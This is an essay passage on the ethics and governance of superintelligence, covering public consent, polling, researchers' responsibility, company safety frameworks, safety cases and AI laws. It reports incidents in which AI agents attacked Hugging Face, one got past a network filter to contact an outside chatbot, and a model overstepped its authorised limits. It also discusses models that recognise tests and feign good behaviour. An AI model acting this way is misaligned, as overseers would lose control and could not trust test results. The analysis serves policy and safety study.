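The hardest objection, stressed by those who favour building superintelligence with care, is that refusing to build it also leaves people to die. Medicine offers a partial answer. Doctors may not test a drug on unwilling patients, even if the results would save more people than the trial would kill, because most of us think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. This supports a company that decides not to build. A government that bans building needs a further reason, because it stops other people from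 offering help. Danger to third parties would be such a reason. A government may stop a chemist from brewing an explosive cure in a block of flats, even if his patient begs for it. People who see no moral difference between killing and letting die will reject this answer, and for them the decision depends on the odds and the number of lives on each side.

### What could stand in for consent

A vote would be much better than letting ten men in a room decide, because voters can remove whoever made the decision. But Americans are only about 4% of the people whom an American superintelligence would endanger. Most people also think that a 51% majority may raise everyone's taxes but may not risk the lives of the other 49% for its own benefit.

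Public deliberation could show what risk people would accept after hearing the evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens, studied the country's abortion law before the 2018 referendum. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed climate change. A similar group could spend months questioning AI researchers and then say what risk, if any, it found tolerable. Its members could not consent for everyone else, but their judgment would be better informed than most voters' and less self-interested than a company's.

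A company would have to compensate people in advance, since extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Jones uses a value of $250,000 per year of life for Americans. At that rate, 40 years of life are worth $10 million, so compensation for a 1% risk of losing them would be $100,000 per person. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would take $820 trillion, or about seven years of the world's economic output. The company could reduce the total by using lower values in poorer countries, but then it would be treating poor people's lives as cheaper to put at risk.

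Companies could instead promise everyone a share of any enormous future profits, an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues called a "windfall clause" in 2020. This would help meet Hansson's condition that those at risk should benefit. However, it would pay out only if the machine worked, when people would least need compensation.

### What the polls found

Polls can show whether companies are entitled to assume that the public supports them, although answering a survey is not the same as agreeing to risk one's life. Polls also give some idea of how close the world is to the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for.

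Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The survey described "superhuman AI" in almost the same terms as superintelligence. Respondents were also told that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI. That last statement may have made some of them more worried.

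In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of respondents said that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable, including 30% who said never. Another 16% wanted development to continue through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, with only 5% choosing the latter. Respondents did see benefits, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it. When asked who should decide, they ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, though there can't have been many of them in the sample.

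Survey answers depend heavily on wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of these, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. But when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. They preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

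These answers are consistent, because the ban would cover many systems that are not smarter than humans. In offering the choice, the pollsters also described the standards as including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Someone who doubts that such guardrails are possible might prefer the ban. Many voters seem to want whatever will keep AI under control, but a poll can't establish which policy would do that.

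Most other polls ask about AI in general, so they say less about superintelligence:

- Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% of US adults thought so, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow.
- In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
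- Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% put speed first.
- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Half said AI was good for them personally.

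In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of those who knew most about what current AI can do called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of those who knew least. This weakens a reply companies might make, that the public doesn't understand the technology. Non-experts also have a sensible reason to be more cautious than experts. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for someone who has to rely on them.

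Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. A Russian online poll of 1,800 adults, taken from 3 to 6 November 2026, covered fears that AI could escape human control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called these fears definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified, and 31% exaggerated. The poll question didn't cover superintelligence or what anyone should do about it, so the results show that many Russians share the worry but not whether they would support a ban.

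## What researchers and engineers owe

Building a superintelligence requires skilled staff, so a few thousand researchers and engineers have a choice that the rest of the public lacks. They can refuse the work, or do it and warn others about it. Edge's essay on the ten young men gives those closest to the work the greatest responsibility for anticipating its dangers. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues put most of the responsibility on AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. But a developer is a company with hundreds or thousands of employees, and it is hard to say how much of its responsibility each of them bears.

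### Why blame is hard to place

Suppose a thousand people work on a model that later causes a disaster. Some gathered data, others wrote training code or ran safety tests, and a manager approved the release. Most of them could truthfully say that the disaster would have happened even without them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem, since one person may have switched off the safeguards, another may have chosen the unsolvable tasks, and a third may have decided in June to let the suspicious activity continue.

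We shouldn't assign each of a thousand people a thousandth of the blame for a harm they caused together. If two people push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each of them is a murderer. But people can still differ in how much responsibility they have. Saeri and colleagues judge responsibility by who is able to deal with a risk, who has a duty to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. By these standards, a safety lead who can block a release has a lot of responsibility, and a technician who replaces faulty chips has little.

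Machines that learn cause a second difficulty. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of such machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they lose direct control.

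One reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its details. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden doesn't know whom it will bite, but he is still responsible if it bites someone. Many builders of AI have predicted the disaster themselves. Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If Anthropic built a superintelligence anyway and it escaped control, its staff could hardly claim that nobody saw the danger.

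Matthias also too quickly dismissed the option of not using the machine. A company that cannot predict how its system will behave can keep it in the laboratory, or release it only where its mistakes would do little harm. If the company releases the system more widely, it owes people a justification for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted what the system did next.

A company can close more of the gap by naming in advance the person who will have to explain a release. *It's Not the AI* (Steffen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar rule, "Clarify Accountability Before Action", among its ten commandments for using AI. The commandments are mostly meant for ordinary people at home and at work, but this one would do more good inside AI companies. The named person would also need the power to stop the release, or the company would only have chosen a scapegoat. Being answerable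 is different from deserving punishment, since a manager who took every reasonable precaution may still owe the victims an explanation and a change of practice.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose an AI company offers an engineer a job speeding up the training of its models. She thinks this is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research, and she expects her work would make a dangerous model arrive ten days sooner. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance that the company will hire someone slightly less able, who would make it arrive eight days sooner.

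If she turns down the job, the expected loss of time is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 days, so taking it adds 2.8 days to the expected loss, not ten. The excuse is partly right, but her contribution would be zero only if the company were certain to find an equally good replacement.

That is least likely for the most important staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are extremely scarce and that competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company wouldn't pay that much for someone it could easily replace.

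In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the work if you don't. He judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that the excuse is sometimes sound, but he thinks people who use it overlook side effects. For example, an engineer who takes the job makes it easier for her friends to take similar ones, and if she refuses, others may start to refuse too.

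Glover also rejects the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. In the same way, if 300 engineers each deprive the world of a seemingly trivial 2.8 days, together they deprive it of more than two years.

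Parfit's answer in *Reasons and Persons*, which doesn't depend on side effects, is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

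This applies well to rival AI companies. If five of them are building the same dangerous machine, each can say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but together they cause the danger. It applies less well to the engineer, because the person who would have taken her job hasn't done anything yet and so isn't acting with her. Glover's answer is more useful to her.

Companies use the same excuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described his colleagues' reasoning as "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports an open letter of 1 December 2026 by Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, who says the company keeps advancing AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He fears that this gives Anthropic a lasting incentive to think badly of its rivals,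 especially Altman and OpenAI, which could reinforce its distrust. Zarkesh admits he was too prejudiced against Altman himself. He may now be too generous, but a company whose excuse depends on its rivals being reckless should ask outsiders whether those rivals are reckless.

### When the most optimistic group decides

Even careful and honest researchers can cause a disaster if each group is free to act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten groups could each release a system that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%.

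The group that acts is the most optimistic one, and it is probably the one that made the mistake. So a laboratory that is alone in thinking a system is safe should become less confident. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position give weight to the others' judgment as well as their own. If the ten groups voted and released the system only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000.

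Real laboratories would benefit less from voting, because they aren't independent. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% with or without a vote.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the ten groups could veto a safe and useful system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it is 65%. The curse is therefore a reason not to let a single group decide, but not always a reason for caution. Anyone who prefers vetoes must also assume that a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay, perhaps because only the delay is reversible.

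Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and asked colleagues not to publish evidence that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and after that the others had little reason to withhold their own results.

### Codes, principles and oaths

Researchers and engineers have several ways to restrain themselves or one another, but few of these have much force behind them.

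| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ACM code of ethics | Members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Expulsion at most, and former members can go on working |
| Asilomar AI principles | Nobody, though thousands of people have endorsed them | None |
| Oaths | Anyone who swears one | None, unless a licensing body enforces it |
| Publication restraint | Anyone who agrees to it | Usually none, though companies can dismiss staff who reveal secrets |
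| Refusal to work | Nobody | The person who refuses may lose the job |
| Resignation | Nobody | The person who resigns loses pay and perhaps shares |
| Whistleblowing | Usually nobody, though the ACM code recommends it in some cases | The whistleblower risks dismissal or a lawsuit, unless a statute prevents it |

Researchers can usually ignore a principle without consequence, but those who try to prevent harm by refusing work, resigning or blowing the whistle may suffer badly for it. A well-designed profession would do roughly the opposite, penalizing researchers who ignore its principles and protecting those who try to prevent harm.

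The 2018 code of the ACM, the largest society of computer scientists, requires members to take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. Reassessment would come too late for a machine that could stop people from withdrawing it, so on a strict reading members should not deploy such a machine at all. But there is little sign that the code affects behaviour. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas about software, and telling people to consider the code made no noticeable difference to their answers. The experiment didn't test whether people would answer differently if breaking the code could end their careers.

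The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 Asilomar AI principles at a conference in California in January 2017, including only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The principles include cooperation between AI developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on self-improving systems. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed the principles, but now run competing AI companies. The principles may have delayed a race between AI developers, but they clearly did not prevent one.

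The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists in his 1995 Nobel lecture, and people in the software industry have since suggested similar oaths for programmers. No good evidence shows that any of these oaths has changed what a laboratory builds. An oath may help someone who already wants to refuse, because they can cite it when a manager presses them.

### Holding back results and experiments

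In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. Two computer scientists who had recently studied at Brown University released a replica they had built in August, and OpenAI released the original in November. By withholding its model, OpenAI could delay others only until they were able to build their own.

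Biologists have had more success when they held back together. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, where AI researchers would meet in 2017, and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

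The moratorium worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The pause was also short, and biologists had an obvious next step. They could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and learn from small experiments whether their fears were justified. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the weakened bacteria. A superintelligence might work out how to escape the laboratory, and the companies that would have to pause are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

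A December 2024 warning about mirror life is a closer match in one respect. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them and natural predators might be unable to digest them. In *Science*, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells and were giving up their own research. Like supporters of a ban on superintelligence, they put the burden of proof on the builder and wanted to act before anyone could run the decisive experiment.

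However, mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and scientists can get most of the medical benefits from mirror-image molecules without making whole organisms. They therefore gave up little by stopping. According to Edge, the most dangerous innovations in synthetic biology are not the most tempting ones, whereas the most powerful methods in AI, such as recursive self-improvement, are also the riskiest. AI is much harder to give up because it may be the most profitable product in history and may cure cancer.

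### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, and the project went on without him. A large group can do more. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. The employees changed their own company for several years but had much less effect on what the military could buy.

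People who resign can warn the public more freely if the company cannot punish them for it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after the reports. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests that they did not feel free to warn the public under their own names.

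Two years later, AI staff were much more willing to sign their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures from employees of leading AI companies at its release and 1,224 a day later, according to TheZvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research.

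The request was modest, since no signatory promised to slow down or stop working. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panic. Amodei also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, so the letter was not a protest against management. It may still help with Parfit's problem of acts that do harm only together, because it makes the possible need for coordination common knowledge, as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said when he signed. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) also quotes his wish that companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

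Coxon gave up more when he resigned on 9 September. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he owned any of his shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as a way to raise Anthropic's value. He had spent three years on the early stage of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would lead to. He was not exposing hidden misconduct, so people can judge his argument without inside information.

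Safety researchers had left both companies with public warnings in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, which was new. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Amodei published his call to slow down three days after the post, but the attack on Hugging Face and the July letter had already pushed him in that direction, so nobody can say how much Coxon contributed.

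There is better evidence that staff can change a company's politics. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI, however, says its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology, and executives had also noticed the public backlash against AI. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such pressure works because companies fear losing staff, and that it can work faster than legislation. The harder an engineer is to replace, the more her objections count, and the less she can excuse herself by saying that someone else would do her job.

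Staff influence also has limits. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak says he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

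The case shows why it is hard to distinguish a warning from a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, which they deny. AI companies have good reasons to protect their designs. The unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks, because the employee most confident that a secret is harmless will be the one to reveal it. But the inquiry began after an article about a design that reportedly made a model's reasoning harder for people to see. If the design did that, it was both a trade secret and a safety concern. An independent body that could receive such information confidentially would let staff report it without publishing it.

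### The comparison with medicine and engineering

Doctors and many engineers need a licence, so their duties can be enforced in ways that a voluntary code cannot. In Britain, doctors must speak up when they think patients are in danger, and can be penalised if they don't. An AI researcher usually risks more by speaking up than by staying silent.

Licensing also helps with the problem of many hands. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel manufacturer had proposed the fatal change to the design, but a licensed engineer had put his seal on the drawings. Missouri later took away his licence and that of the engineer who managed the project. Many people had contributed to the collapse, but everyone knew in advance whose job it was to make sure the design was safe.

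A licence would weaken the engineer's excuse too. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve each frontier model, and one refused because the evidence of safety was too weak, her replacement would have the same duty to refuse. The company could look for someone more compliant, but that person would risk their career by approving the model.

Unlike these professions, AI has no agreed standard of competence for its most important task. Engineers can calculate whether a walkway will hold a crowd, but no one has a comparable way to determine whether a superintelligence will accept correction. A licensing board could still punish people who hid test results or approved a system without testing it. The board would have a much harder time deciding whether someone who had run every known test should have approved the system.

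Software developers have also shown little interest in licences. American engineers could take a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013, but the organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few programmers had any reason to get a licence, because most states don't require one for engineers who design products for a manufacturer.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In the United States, both a nuclear plant and the operators at its controls need a licence. Licensing both laboratories and individuals seems more suitable for AI than licensing individuals alone, because even a conscientious engineer can't make a laboratory safe if its owners won't pay for the safeguards.

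## Whether company promises suffice or law is needed

American law does not require a licence to train a frontier model, so the owners of an AI laboratory mostly decide how safe it has to be. The largest companies have published rules they promise to follow. Some governments have begun to turn such promises into legal duties, and a few members of the US Congress want to replace them with a ban.

### How a company safety framework works

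A safety framework is a company's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. It names a capability threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It also describes tests for whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards the company must have in place if the model has crossed it.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out through testing that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It therefore released the model with filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of its weights. The framework worked as intended, because Anthropic responded to an unclear result with more caution.

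OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model, and at the "Critical" level it also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. So even the top threshold didn't prevent a release, though it limited what most customers could do with the model.

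The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguard, so it has a lot of room to make decisions that suit it. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain difficulty, and it solves 9 of the 20 in the test. That is 45%, but with so few tasks the true rate could easily be anywhere from 26% to 66%. With the same result, one company could report that its model is below the threshold, while another could say that it can't rule out a crossing and add safeguards.

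### Whether the promises held

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of that promise, Anthropic now publishes safety plans and reports on its models' risks.

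There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But the original promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would set the company back. A company with a big lead loses little by pausing and might well have done so without a promise.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some of its work. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,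 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses delayed OpenAI in a very competitive market, so they were more than public relations. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders' office as saying in early September that "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps" to honour their pledges to pause. That criticism was already too harsh on OpenAI, although a two-week pause is a small step for a company that thinks its technology could cause a catastrophe.

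OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September pause either was short or did not delay that model for long. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in those weeks, but it was the only judge of whether it had, and it wanted to release the model.

Outside evaluators with permanent access could make such judgments less private, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them. Outside access has since produced at least one useful result. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the estimate used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covered only well-specified tasks. No law required Anthropic to give METR the access it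 needed to make this estimate. On 6 November, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

However, evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are in a weak position. An AI company can send them away or decide what they report unless its contract with them prevents it. The owner of a US nuclear power plant has neither power over the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at every plant. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that may also make other staff hesitate to talk to evaluators.

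### What a safety case adds

A framework tells a company what to do when a test gives a certain result. A safety case explains why anyone should believe that the result means the system is safe. Suppose a company wants to test how well its agents can hack. Its safety case might go like this:

- **Claim:** No agent in the test can reach a computer outside it.
- **Argument:** The only ways out are the network gateway and the server that supplies software, and the company has closed both.
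- **Evidence:** Engineers have checked the settings, and hired hackers failed to get out in 500 attempts.
- **Rebuttal:** The agents may be better than the hired hackers, or may find a third way out.

The rebuttal is the most useful part, because the company has to answer it or make a weaker claim. Here the company could answer it by disconnecting the test computers from every outside network, which would stop even a very good hacker. A written case might have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when its staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue, because someone would have had to explain why the activity did not undermine the claim that the agents were isolated.

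Britain has long experience with safety cases. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the government then required every offshore operator to submit a safety case, which the regulator must accept before the platform can run. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

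In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before continued frontier training. Making the case then is better than waiting until just before release, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. But it is also harder, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models and on a promise to stop at set points during training to check whether the new model is behaving as predicted.

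The main objection to a safety case for a superintelligence would be that the machine might recognise when it was being tested and behave well only until it could overpower people. Nobody has a good answer to that yet. An honest safety case would therefore fail, and a company that wrote and approved its own would be under great pressure to overlook the failure. A regulator whose approval was required would at least not lose money by rejecting the case.

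### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The Trump administration generally prefers voluntary cooperation to legal requirements. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The administration opposes mandatory licensing. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that America would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar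 Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He may have meant AI in general rather than machines that surpass people at everything, because in the same speech he proposed "super intelligence" as a better name for all AI.

An auditor can do some good without legal backing. A board member who receives a bad report will find it hard to claim ignorance later. The Federal Trade Commission can also penalise a company for deceiving the public, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. But a company can avoid that risk by promising little, in vague words. "We maintain strong internal controls" is much harder to disprove than "we will not train a model above this threshold until an outside auditor agrees".

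Casar objects that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That is slightly exaggerated, because film studios rate their own films and many industries write their own technical standards. But it is true of industries that could kill large numbers of people, such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

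### What the existing laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable models. Whether these laws cover a model depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Roughly the same developers as in California |
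| **Main duties** | Document the model. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| **Largest penalty** | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
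| **Start date** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in a bill called SB 315.

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes, so a Californian fine would hardly matter to it except as bad publicity. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither American law allows a regulator to do.

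California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, because the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the developer may change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented that. An earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

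The laws also don't cover some of what went wrong in 2026. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack did not qualify. The European rules mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so they are poorly suited to a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

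These laws still go further than promises, because they require every large developer to publish a framework, including those that would prefer not to, and give whistleblowers in California some protection if they go to the authorities. They make the companies' decisions more visible but leave most of them to the companies. That is a sensible first step if AI is a normal technology, because regulators can learn from incidents and tighten the rules later, but it isn't enough if the first serious failure may be irreversible.

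The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also replace them. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated as a draft in June, opens with a part on governing frontier AI. A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test every model above 10²⁶ operations for dangerous behaviour. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year of fines at the minimum rate would cost the company with $50 billion in revenue less than 1% of that.

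### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar want to go much further. On 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), which treats AI at three levels.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could build or deploy such a system, however safe they thought it was. The ban is therefore stricter than the one in the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

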